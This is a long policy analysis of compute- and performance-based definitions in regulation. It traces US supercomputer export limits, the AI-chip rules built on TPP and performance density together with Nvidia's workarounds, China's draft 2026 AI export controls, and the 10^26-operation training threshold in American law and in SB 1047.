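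Definitions based on use have two advantages over rules on inputs. Nobody has to count operations, and the wording should go out of date slowly. Colorado's definition would have covered a bank's regression model in 1990 and would cover a language model that assesses loan applications now, although the language model took well over a trillion times as much computing to build. The list of uses will need additions, which is consistent with Schuett's analysis of applications, but the main uses, such as employment, housing and lending, should change little.

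Such a definition cannot apply before a system is used. That is enough for an employer's ranking tool, which does no harm until the employer ranks someone with it, but a model that could help someone build a biological weapon is a worry as soon as it exists, even if it never plays a part in a consequential decision about a consumer. The Center for Data Innovation observes that laws on frontier models deal with mass casualties and billion-dollar damage, while discrimination and the misuse of personal data belong to a separate layer of law.

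## An early test: American export controls on supercomputers

From the early 1990s, the United States used a computer's speed to help decide whether an exporter needed a licence. It did so because the same computer could simulate a nuclear explosion or forecast the weather, and a customs officer could not tell which it would be used for. Before the 1990s, there were only a few supercomputers, and American firms made almost all of them, according to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson 2006), a report for Congress.

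The government measured a computer's speed by its composite theoretical performance (CTP), expressed in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). It raised its CTP limits many times before replacing the measure in 2006.

### How exporters calculated the figure

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994), a rule from the Commerce Department office that issued licences, sets out the calculation in three steps. The exporter first finds how many millions of additions or multiplications each processor can complete per second. The second step adjusts for word length, the number of bits (binary digits) in each number the processor handles:

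adjustment = 1/3 + word length / 96

The adjustment is 1 for 64-bit numbers and 2/3 for 32-bit numbers, so work on longer numbers counts for more. In the third step, the exporter adds up the processors' performance, counting the fastest in full and the others only in part, because processors working together lose time exchanging data. If the processors have separate memories but fast connections, the second to the 32nd count for 75 per cent each, and the share falls to 30 per cent beyond the 256th.

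Suppose a processor completes 500 million 64-bit additions per second, which gives it a rating of 500 MTOPS. A machine with sixteen of them would then rate:

500 + 15 × 0.75 × 500 = 6,125 MTOPS

However, under the rule, exporters were not to combine the performance ratings of processors connected by a local area network, the kind that links computers in an office. Sixteen 500-MTOPS computers on such a network counted as sixteen separate machines, regardless of their combined performance.

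### Seven revisions in eight years

In 1992 the Commerce Department required a licence to export computers above 195 MTOPS. In February 1994 it raised the threshold in its definition of a "supercomputer" from 195 to 1,500 MTOPS. American officials had wanted 2,000, but Japan, the other main manufacturer, would not agree to that.

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) removed the word "supercomputer", much as Schuett later recommended for "AI". The new rules sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy computers of any speed, while states such as Iran and North Korea could buy almost nothing. Most of the later argument concerned Tier 3, about fifty countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. The table gives the speeds above which exports to Tier 3 needed a licence. Buyers connected with nuclear, chemical,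 biological or missile programmes faced stricter rules.

| Rule | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) | Rise in civilian limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 | – |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000, then 6,500 from January 2000 | × 1.8 |
| March 2000 | 20,000 | 6,500, then 12,500 from August 2000 | × 1.6 |
| October 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 | × 1.4 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 | × 3.0 |
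| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 | × 2.2 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in just over six years, doubling about every fifteen months on average. The government left the limit unchanged for three and a half years, then raised it five times in 31 months. Measured from the 195 MTOPS of 1992, the increase was nearly a thousandfold in ten years, although the early figures applied to a different set of countries.

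Officials had expected to revise the limits. In 1996 they predicted that computers of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be widely available within two years, and they wanted a policy to last 18 to 24 months. By 1999 they had promised a review every six months, but even that schedule was sometimes too slow. The March notice in the Federal Register (2000) set a military limit of 12,500 MTOPS to take effect on 14 August, but on 30 August the President announced a limit of 28,000 for everyone. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) added the new figure to the regulations in October.

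The limits followed the market closely. In August 2000 computer makers expected eight-processor machines of 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available early the next year, so the government set the limit slightly above that. The rise to 190,000 MTOPS matched the rating of a popular server with 32 Intel Itanium processors. The Federal Register (2002) notice attributes this rise to "the widespread availability of computers".

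Officials forgot to update some figures. One provision on handling licence applications used a level of 500 MTOPS, which they later admitted they had "repeatedly overlooked" while raising the main limits.

### The Power Mac G4

On 31 August 1999 Apple released the Power Mac G4, a desktop computer. TechJunkie, a technology website, rates the 450 MHz model at 2,775 MTOPS. No official document in the record confirms that number, but if it is right, that model exceeded the 2,000 MTOPS at which some of the Tier 3 rules began.

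Apple used this in its marketing. Freethink's *When the Mac was a "munition"* quotes Steve Jobs, Apple's co-founder, telling the launch audience that the government classified the machine as a supercomputer and prohibited Apple from exporting it to more than fifty countries. A television advertisement showed the machine surrounded by tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Apple made marketing gold from the Power Mac G4 supercomputer export ban* still describes the episode as a ban.

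The actual rule was milder. Under the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999), Apple needed a licence to sell the machine to military buyers in Tier 3. Before shipping to civilian buyers there, it had to notify the government and wait ten days, and it could then ship if no department objected. It also had to report each sale afterwards.

Still, the rule clearly covered too many computers. Asiaweek's *iMac, G3, But No G4?* (1999) described Hong Kong's newspaper designers as the ideal customers for the G4, since Apple claimed that it ran the image editor Photoshop twice as fast as the fastest Pentium PC. The government had already concluded that computers of up to 6,500 MTOPS were too widely available to control. But a 1997 law required the President to report to Congress and wait about six months before raising the notification level.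 The higher level took effect on 23 January 2000, so for its first five months the Power Mac was subject to a rule that officials had decided to relax before its release. Later that year, Congress shortened the wait to 60 days.

The same law required officials to check on computers after delivery. In January 2002 a Commerce Department official testified that there was a backlog of about 700 inspections, some of them for machines no longer fast enough to be controlled. Having to check those machines probably did more harm than Apple's paperwork, because it left inspectors less time for computers that mattered.

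### Clusters and the GAO's verdict

By the late 1990s, engineers could link ordinary computers into a cluster and divide one large calculation among them. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which investigates federal programmes for Congress, concluded that this had made the controls "ineffective". *Export Controls* (GAO, 2000) reports that people had used readily available parts to build clusters of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit for a single machine. One cluster pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a Tier 3 country.

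Clustering was also cheap. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, estimated that clustering added only 10 to 30 per cent to the cost of the computers. Much of the software was free. Clustering was a loophole in the controls, since a buyer could lawfully reach a restricted level of performance by connecting many small computers.

Clusters performed at most about a third as well as the best purpose-built parallel machines, and officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, said they were harder to run than to build. Some problems cannot be divided into parts that run at the same time, and a battlefield system may need its answer too quickly for a cluster to provide it. GAO accepted that limits on single machines could still work for military tasks of this kind, but nobody had established how many such tasks there were.

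GAO also objected that MTOPS depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored such things as the time it takes to fetch data from memory, so a computer's real performance could differ from its rating by a factor of two. It also criticized how the government justified its limits. The government's August 2000 report to Congress covered only 22 of the 172 known military uses of computers up to the new limit, and did not assess what any of them would mean for national security. This seems the more serious criticism, because a limit that rises whenever faster computers go on sale reflects what exporters want to sell and is a poor guide to which computers are dangerous. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis when the limit rose to 190,000 MTOPS.

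Finding a better measure was difficult. Counting processors would have been simpler, but experts did not agree on what a processor was. A standard speed test would have been more realistic, but results changed with the operating system, and industry representatives warned that designers could work around any particular test. Another proposal would have controlled only computers fast enough for the published list of the world's 500 most powerful. That limit would have updated automatically, but it would have followed the market even more closely than the existing one.

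The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, argued in 2001 that no technical measure was adequate and that the controls should end. Defenders of the controls replied that an imperfect measure was better than none. President Clinton also favoured ending the controls, but the 1997 law required them. In January 2001 he raised the limit to 85,000 instead. The Bureau of Export Administration gave the clustering of personal computers as one reason (*Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001*, 2001). In 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing the law's requirements.

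### Adjusted peak performance

In April 2006 the United States replaced CTP with adjusted peak performance (APP), a measure it had agreed on with the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of forty states that coordinate export controls. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), CTP overstated the scientific ability of ordinary computers by as much as a factor of two, because it counted the multimedia instructions that cheap processors had gained, which do many calculations on short numbers. (A correction of that size would have put the Power Mac below 2,000 MTOPS.) CTP also failed to separate ordinary machines from vector supercomputers, expensive special-order machines that apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and that mattered more for national security.

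APP counts only calculations on numbers of 64 bits or more, and multiplies their peak rate by a weight:

APP = weight × trillions of 64-bit operations per second

The weight is 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The Bureau of Industry and Security calls these weights "a rough approximation" of the processors' relative performance on real work. The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (trillions of operations per second). A vector machine reached it at about 0.83 teraflops before weighting, and any other machine at 2.5.

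The change corrected the formula and aimed the rule at a smaller group of machines, but it did not stop clustering. The government acknowledged that Chinese clusters of ordinary parts were already among the world's fastest computers, and took them into account when setting the limit. The weights also brought back the problem of definition, because applying them meant deciding what counted as a vector processor. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the official case for the limit still did not fully meet the law's requirements. According to Visual Compliance's *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*, the Wassenaar members agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit.

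### What carries over to AI

The clustering problem applies most directly to rules about chips. AI developers already train models on thousands of chips at once, so buyers can respond to a limit on the speed of each chip by using more of the slower ones. How well the limit works depends on how much performance they lose and how much more they pay. In 2000, the extra cost of clustering was too small to deter anyone.

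A measure that works for one use can also fail for another. APP ignores short numbers because they matter little in weapons simulation, but AI training relies on them heavily, so a chip could be excellent for AI and have an unremarkable APP score. Total processing performance, the measure in today's export rules for AI chips, counts short-number arithmetic and adjusts for bit length, as CTP did.

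The comparison is weaker on supply. In 2000, manufacturers made tens of thousands of ordinary processors a month, and any of them could go into a cluster. Today a single company makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and ordinary processors are a poor replacement for them. That gives governments more control than they had over personal computers. But supercomputers also came from very few firms at first, and this stopped mattering once mass-market processors were good enough. A chip rule would have the same problem if ordinary chips became good enough for AI.

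A computer's speed was also a worse proxy for military danger than training compute is for what an AI model can do. American engineers designed the F-22 fighter with a supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS, far below the limits of the late 1990s, and scientists designed the first atomic bombs with slide rules. No plausible limit could have separated military computers from civilian ones. Scaling laws link training compute more closely, though imperfectly, to a model's abilities.

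Developers cannot avoid a compute threshold for models by clustering computers, because the threshold counts total operations. But keeping it current could be harder than it was for the limit on computers, which rose 27-fold in six years. If training compute kept doubling every six months, as it did up to 2023, a threshold meant to keep pace would have to rise by the same factor in under two and a half years.

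## American export controls on AI chips

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the fastest AI chips to China to keep the Chinese armed forces from using AI to design weapons and plan operations. The restrictions rely on entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, the government's catalogue of goods whose export may need a licence. The entry covers "integrated circuits" above certain speeds, so the restrictions do not depend on a definition of AI, and an exporter can classify a chip without knowing what anyone will compute with it.

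The Commerce Department has since rewritten the entry, largely because Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, made versions for China that fell just outside it.

### The limit on connection speed

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence only for chips that met two conditions. The first was a processing score of at least 4,800, calculated by multiplying trillions of operations per second by the bit length of each operation. The second was the ability to exchange data with chips other than memory at 600 gigabytes per second or more.

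The second condition mattered because training a large model uses thousands of chips, which constantly pass intermediate results to one another. If the connections are slow, the chips spend time waiting. A gaming card that calculates quickly but has slow connections is less useful for this work, and the 2022 rule did not restrict such cards.

Both limits closely matched the specifications of Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, which performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, giving it a score of 4,992, and connects at exactly 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia could keep selling to China by reducing either figure, and it reduced the connection speed. The A800 was an A100 with its connection slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. The H800 was a version of the newer H100 with roughly half the connection speed, but it still scored more than three times the processing limit.

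Buyers paid some price for the slower connections. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported that it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s and set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage communication. But the model was very good, and American officials had already decided that the limit was not working. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some uncontrolled chips could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule dropped the connection limit, after which the processing scores of the A800 and H800 were enough to require a licence. (One reply to a commenter in the same document still says that the Bureau is keeping the limit, but the new entry does not contain it.)

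The extra condition narrowed the rule, as Schuett's analysis would predict, and it gave the manufacturer a second way out, and a cheap one.

### Total processing performance and performance density

The 2022 rule also failed to define "operation". Commenters complained that the industry had no consistent definition, and that the rule's mention of "bit-manipulation operations" could cover almost any data processing. In 2023 the Bureau based its measure on one calculation, the multiply-accumulate, in which a processor multiplies two numbers and adds a third. This calculation takes up most of the computing time in neural networks.

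The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reprints the formula for total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulates per second, in trillions. The formula multiplies by 2 because the industry counts each multiply-accumulate as two operations. The bit length is that of the longest input to the multiplication. The exporter adds up the result for every processing unit on the chip and, if the chip can work at several bit lengths, uses the highest total. A chip that performs 150 trillion 16-bit multiply-accumulates per second therefore scores 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800.

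The second formula measures how tightly the designer has packed that performance:

performance density = TPP / applicable die area

The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and its area is measured in square millimetres. Only silicon with modern, non-planar transistors counts towards that area. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, takes this to mean manufacturing generations of about 16 nanometres or below. A designer therefore can't reduce a chip's density by adding cheap, older silicon.

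The entry combines the two measures in four bands:

| Paragraph of 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Data-centre chip going to China (2023 rule) |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Licence, normally refused |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Licence, normally refused |
| b.1 | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 | Notify the government 25 days ahead |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 | Notify the government 25 days ahead |

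The rule measures density to address clustering, the weakness that GAO found in the supercomputer controls. If a manufacturer cut the H100's design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would score about 3,960, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could install four. But each quarter would be as dense as the whole, so paragraph a.2 would still apply. A tenth of an H100 would score 1,583 and would not be covered, because none of the bands extends below 1,600. The buyer would then need ten chips on ten separate circuit boards, since CSET points out that chips on a shared board count together.

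CSET thinks the Bureau added a performance density threshold because simply lowering the TPP limit to 1,600 would have caught discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming cards. Performance density separates new, efficient chips from old ones of similar speed, so it is a proxy for how advanced the manufacturing is.

### Three chips

Applying the formulas to three of Nvidia's chips, using the company's published speeds, gives these results:

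| Chip | Peak rate (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Die area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989.4 at 16 bits | 15,830 | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 at 16 bits | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 |
| RTX 4090 | 660.6 at 8 bits | 5,285 | 609 | 8.7 |

The published rates already include the factor of 2, so multiplying them by the bit length gives the score. Nvidia's headline figure for the H100 is twice the rate that counts under the rule, because Nvidia assumes that the chip can skip many multiplications by zero. Even at the lower rate, the H100 scores more than three times the limit of 4,800.

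Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold in paragraph b.1. That exceeds the 1,600 threshold in paragraph b.2, but b.2 also requires a density of at least 3.2, and the H20's is 2.9. If Nvidia had put the same TPP on a die of 740 square millimetres or less, the density would have reached 3.2 and sellers would have had to notify the government.

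A buyer would need nearly seven H20s to match the arithmetic performance of one H100. This penalty is much larger than the one for clustering computers in 2000, so by this measure the 2023 rule worked far better than the old limits.

The RTX 4090, a video game card, would score only about 2,640 based on its 32-bit speed, but its 8-bit speed gives it 5,285, and the highest score counts. Nvidia responded with a card for China, the RTX 4090 D, which scores about 4,700 and is slower by a margin few gamers would notice.

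### "Designed or marketed for use in datacenters"

The four bands would cover a growing share of gaming hardware if they applied to every chip. A note to the entry therefore exempts chips that score below 4,800 and are not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters." Gaming chips that score 4,800 or more are still covered but are subject to lighter rules. For example, anyone sending an RTX 4090 to China had to notify the government and wait 25 days, a procedure like the one for the Power Mac.

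This brings back a test that depends on words as well as numbers. A chip with a TPP of 4,000 and a density of 8 needs a licence that the government will probably refuse if its maker sells it for servers, but needs none under this entry if it is sold for games. CSET expects officials to look for features that only data centres use, such as a high-bandwidth connection socket, and for claims in press releases and datasheets. DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology publication, observed that the controls had extended from processing power to areas of application.

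The wording is still easier to apply than New York's test of how heavily an employer relies on a score, because advertising is public, unlike a recruiter's reasoning. But a maker controls its own advertising, and a buyer can put gaming cards in a data centre however they are advertised. The Bureau accepted that risk because, as it explained in 2023, it did not want the bands to "increasingly control" gaming chips as they got faster. The exemption does not fully prevent this, because the 4,800 threshold is fixed and the RTX 4090 had already passed it.

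CSET reports that factories making chips for other companies lack the technology to work out TPP or density from the design files they receive. The 2025 rule requires them to presume that any advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip. An approved designer can rebut this by attesting to the chip's TPP and density. Otherwise, the factory or an approved packaging company can show that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (the H100 has 80 billion). The transistor count is a proxy for TPP, itself a proxy, and a factory may estimate it by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors that fit in a square millimetre.

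For chips without high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI processors use, this limit rises automatically to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. Such a schedule, which the supercomputer controls never had, is a sensible way to keep the limit current. The drafting is weaker, because the text does not cover 2028.

### The AI Diffusion Rule and the H20

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended the licence requirement for the most powerful chips worldwide. Close allies could avoid most of the burden. Most other countries not under arms embargoes received a national allowance of about 790 million TPP through 2027, equivalent to roughly 50,000 H100s. Such an allowance addresses clustering directly, because buying more of the slower chips uses up the same total. The allowance was never really tested, because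 in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it.

In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence, even though the chip still fell outside every band. Nvidia told investors that the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed or connection speed.

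The concern about memory was reasonable, because a finished model has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly as it generates an answer, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. The H20 has about 15 per cent of the H100's TPP but faster memory. TPP was a fair measure of a chip's value for training but a poor measure of its value for running models, and running models became more important as developers began to use more computing power to produce answers. The 2025 text also controlled high-bandwidth memory sold separately, but exempted memory packaged with a processor, such as the H20's.

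Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration reversed the decision three months later and assured Nvidia that it could resume shipments. The H20's legal position had now changed twice with no change to the chip or the published formula, which shows that a numerical rule is predictable only if officials apply it predictably.

### H200s, with conditions

President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that he would allow sales of Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X to China in return for a 25 per cent fee to the government (JD Supra, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on 15 January. Chips still need a licence, but officials now consider applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. They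 still presume that they will refuse applications for faster chips, including Nvidia's B200, which has a TPP of about 36,000.

*BIS Reverses Course*, by the data-centre services company Introl, calculates a TPP of 15,832 for the H200 and 20,800 for the MI325X. The MI325X is within 1 per cent of the limit, so the Bureau seems to have set the limit to fit products it had already decided to allow, as the government had done with supercomputers. The H200 has essentially the same TPP as the H100. Chips with that score had faced almost certain refusal since 2022, but the Bureau now considers applications to export them.

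The conditions limit sales more than the performance thresholds do. A seller's total shipments of a product to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. The seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders, and an independent American laboratory must test samples from every shipment. Before this testing requirement, the rules relied on the speeds that manufacturers advertised.

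The rule also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when it appeared, so a new chip designed to score 20,900 would not qualify. This blocks the method used for the A800 and the H20. The volume cap has a similar effect because it is half of a chip's American sales, which would be zero for a chip sold only in China.

Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that he pressed his staff to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China faster. But in July 2026 he told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says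 Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026).

By then China was also holding up the trade. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries to the technology companies ByteDance and Tencent that August, which needed Chinese import licences. Each company apparently had American permission for up to 100,000 chips but had to keep most of them outside the mainland. In November a House of Representatives committee released records of American approvals for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026. EconoTimes (2026), in its report on the records, says that the entries carry the label "Approved, not shipped".

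At the end of 2026, the 2023 formulas still determine which chips need a licence, and the January 2026 rule determines which licence applications have a chance of approval. The number of chips that reach China depends at least as much on the Chinese government as on these rules.

### Renting a chip instead of buying it

A Chinese company can also use a controlled chip without importing it by renting time on one in a foreign data centre. American export law covers the movement of goods, software and technology, and a rented chip stays where it is. At a typical rate of use, 10,000 H100s rented for a month would supply about 10^25 operations, more than a quarter of what Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model.

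The 2023 rule extended the controls to 43 more countries and to companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate, because the Bureau had learned that Chinese firms were buying chips through foreign subsidiaries. In CSET's example, an application to send H100s to Saudi Arabia would probably fail if the recipient were a subsidiary of Alibaba but succeed if it were a subsidiary of a French company. But Chinese firms could still rent computing power from cloud companies based outside China, including American ones. The Bureau asked for comments on whether cloud companies should have to check who their customers are.

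Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, argues that the controls depend on keeping restricted users off cloud services and stopping them from pooling weaker chips, but provide no way to do either. The January 2026 rule goes a little further by requiring applicants to list remote users from China and seven other places, such as Russia and Iran, and buyers to screen their customers. These checks apply only to chips exported to China under the new policy, so they do not cover most of the foreign data centres where a Chinese developer would rent computing power.

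Congress has considered a more general measure, the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted chips as it controls their export. The House passed the bill in January 2026 and sent it to the Senate. Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift* (2026) noted that physical exports were becoming easier while legislation could make cloud access harder.

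A reasonable argument for not restricting the rental of chips is that a cloud company can see who its customer is and cut the customer off, which nobody can do with a chip that is already in Shenzhen. This argument depends on the company checking who its customers are. A limit on the speed of each chip makes little sense for renters, who can pay for more hours. A rule on rental would work better if it counted total operations, as the laws on training compute do.

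Some chips also reach China through smuggling, which is a failure of enforcement and not a loophole.

### Did the controls hold Chinese developers back?

In 2023 CSET expected that Chinese companies would have to use stockpiled and less advanced chips, at least in the short term, and that Chinese cloud companies would lose ground to American ones. It called the controls' effect on China's military use of AI an open question. Their effect on commercial developers is easier to observe but just as hard to measure, because nobody knows what those developers would have built with unlimited H100s.

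Defenders of the controls can cite evidence from Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder said in 2024 that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not a lack of money. ByteDance and Tencent sought H200s in 2026, two years after American companies had started using them, so Chinese chips probably did not meet all their needs. The best Chinese models also remain some months behind the best American ones.

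Critics reply that the gap is small and that the controls helped to create a rival chip industry. In 2023, one commenter told the Bureau that the rules had significantly boosted Chinese suppliers of materials. The Bureau replied that it knew Chinese companies might fill the gaps, but had aimed at items that China could not make. By August 2026, James was reporting that domestic chips dominated the Chinese market and that the H200 had arrived too late for Nvidia. Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, notes that David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, had already described China as "rejecting" the H200 before the January rule came out.

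DeepSeek, the critics' favourite example, is weaker evidence against the controls than it appears. It trained its V3 model on H800s, which Nvidia could lawfully sell to China until October 2023. The model's success is therefore good evidence about the badly chosen connection limit, but much weaker evidence about what a tighter rule would have done. The rise of Chinese chips is also hard to attribute to Washington alone, since Beijing restricted imports of the H200 when China could have bought it.

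The controls probably made computing power scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers, who have had to spend effort on using it economically. They also encouraged Chinese chipmakers, and the evidence so far doesn't settle whether the benefit outweighs that drawback. It does show that limiting chips has not kept China from building capable models.

### China's draft controls of October 2026

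China's government now wants to restrict exports of some Chinese AI models. On 16 October 2026, two ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (Chan, 2026) describes the AI entries as ranging from advanced large models to agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The commerce ministry calls the revision routine and says it targets no particular country, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

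The draft relies mostly on descriptions. According to *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), in the state newspaper Global Times, the banned exports include the core technologies of large models trained on "national key sensitive data" and of agents that serve important infrastructure, national defence or core government work. An official could not check either description against a datasheet, because somebody has to decide which data is sensitive and which technologies are core. The ministries probably want that discretion.

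Natural News' *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) says that restrictions could apply to models with 2 trillion or more parameters, or with certain leading capabilities. Natural News has a poor reputation for accuracy, so the figure may be wrong. If it is right, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above the threshold.

A parameter threshold would be easy to verify but also easy to avoid. A developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion parameters, or distil a larger model into a smaller one. The alternative test of leading capabilities may be meant to catch such models, but applying it would require judgement that a parameter threshold does not.

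The draft also treats remote access differently from American law. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but excludes access through programming interfaces, which let other companies' software use a model. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) describes this as a distinction between transferring a technology and providing access to it. American officials have worried for three years about the same gap in their own rules, but the Chinese ministries left it open on purpose so that their companies can keep selling the use of a model abroad without moving the model itself out of China.

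## The threshold of 10^26 training operations in American law

American rules on domestic AI development have relied mainly on a threshold of 10^26 total operations in training. President Biden introduced it in an executive order in October 2023. President Trump has since revoked the order, but California, New York and Illinois have put the same figure into their laws.

### A placeholder in an executive order

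Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". The definition in the Federal Register was mostly qualitative. It covered models that were trained on broad data, had at least tens of billions of parameters and worked across many contexts. They also had to perform well, or be easy to modify to perform well, at tasks that posed a serious risk to security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons. A developer could hardly know before training whether a model would meet this definition.

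The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions and supplied interim figures. Companies had to report on any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, with a lower figure for models trained mainly on biological sequences. They also had to report any computing cluster in a single data centre that had fast internal connections and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second.

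At its full speed of 10^20 operations per second, a cluster of that size would complete 10^26 operations in about twelve days. At a more realistic 40 per cent of full speed, it would need about a month. The cluster figure thus let the government identify who could soon produce a reportable model. It was less carefully drafted than the export rules because it did not specify a bit length. Reaching 10^20 operations per second takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic but about 50,000 in 8-bit arithmetic. A company could also have stayed below the figure by dividing its chips between two sites.

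ABC News' *How do you know when AI is powerful enough to be dangerous?* explained the rule but confused an amount of computing with a speed. It described the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", which would take a million clusters of the minimum size covered by the order.

Commerce proposed a detailed reporting rule in September 2024, but Trump revoked the order when he took office the following January.

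### Why 10^26

No released model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations when Biden signed the order. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, an article from LawAI, puts the threshold at roughly five times the compute used to train OpenAI's GPT-4. According to the Center for Data Innovation, the first model to exceed it was Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025.

Drafters wanted to cover the next generation of models and exempt existing ones. In a 2024 letter quoted by ABC News, Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's bills, told the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that developers had already tested the released models for highly hazardous capabilities. He called the threshold "a clear way to exclude" many models known to be incapable of critical harm.

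That is a good reason for not choosing a lower figure in 2024, but it does not show that models above 10^26 are dangerous, or that later models below it will be as harmless as the ones Wiener had in mind. Sara Hooker, who led research at the AI company Cohere, saw "no clear scientific support" for using such figures as a proxy for risk. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which supported Wiener's bill, replied that the count was the best measure available and that its faults did not justify doing nothing. His reply is an argument for counting operations in general and does not explain the choice of 10^26.

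Ben Horowitz, the investment firm's co-founder, asked what would happen if curing cancer required a model of that size. His objection would be serious if the law banned such models, but Biden's order only required companies to report them.

### SB 1047 and the cost test

Wiener's first bill, SB 1047, went well beyond reports. It would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, and would have prohibited them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Under the text in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, training had to cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices as well as use more than 10^26 operations (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024).

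Clark (2024), in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, estimated what such a run would cost. Jack Clark is a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic. He assumed H100s that can perform 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, run at 40 per cent of that speed and rent for $2 an hour:

operations per chip-hour = 2,000 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 3,600 = 2.88 × 10^18

chip-hours = 10^26 / (2.88 × 10^18) ≈ 34.7 million

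cost ≈ 34.7 million × $2 ≈ $69 million

On these assumptions, SB 1047 would not have covered a run just over 10^26 operations, because it would have cost less than $100 million. A run would have reached that cost at about 1.44 × 10^26 operations. If the price of computing had then halved, that number of operations would have doubled. The cost test would therefore have raised the threshold automatically as chips improved.

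The cost threshold made the scope of the bill less certain. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 runs at half the speed Clark assumed, so the same number of operations would cost about $139 million and the bill would apply. The bill also let developers assess the cost themselves, requiring only that the assessment be reasonable. And a cost threshold allows more computing as prices fall, which helps small companies but gives no protection if dangerous capabilities get cheaper too.

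Under SB 1047, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model (trained it further on additional data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have created a new covered model and become its developer. The bill classed some smaller modifications as "derivatives", and the original developer would have had to take reasonable care that these did not pose unreasonable risks either.

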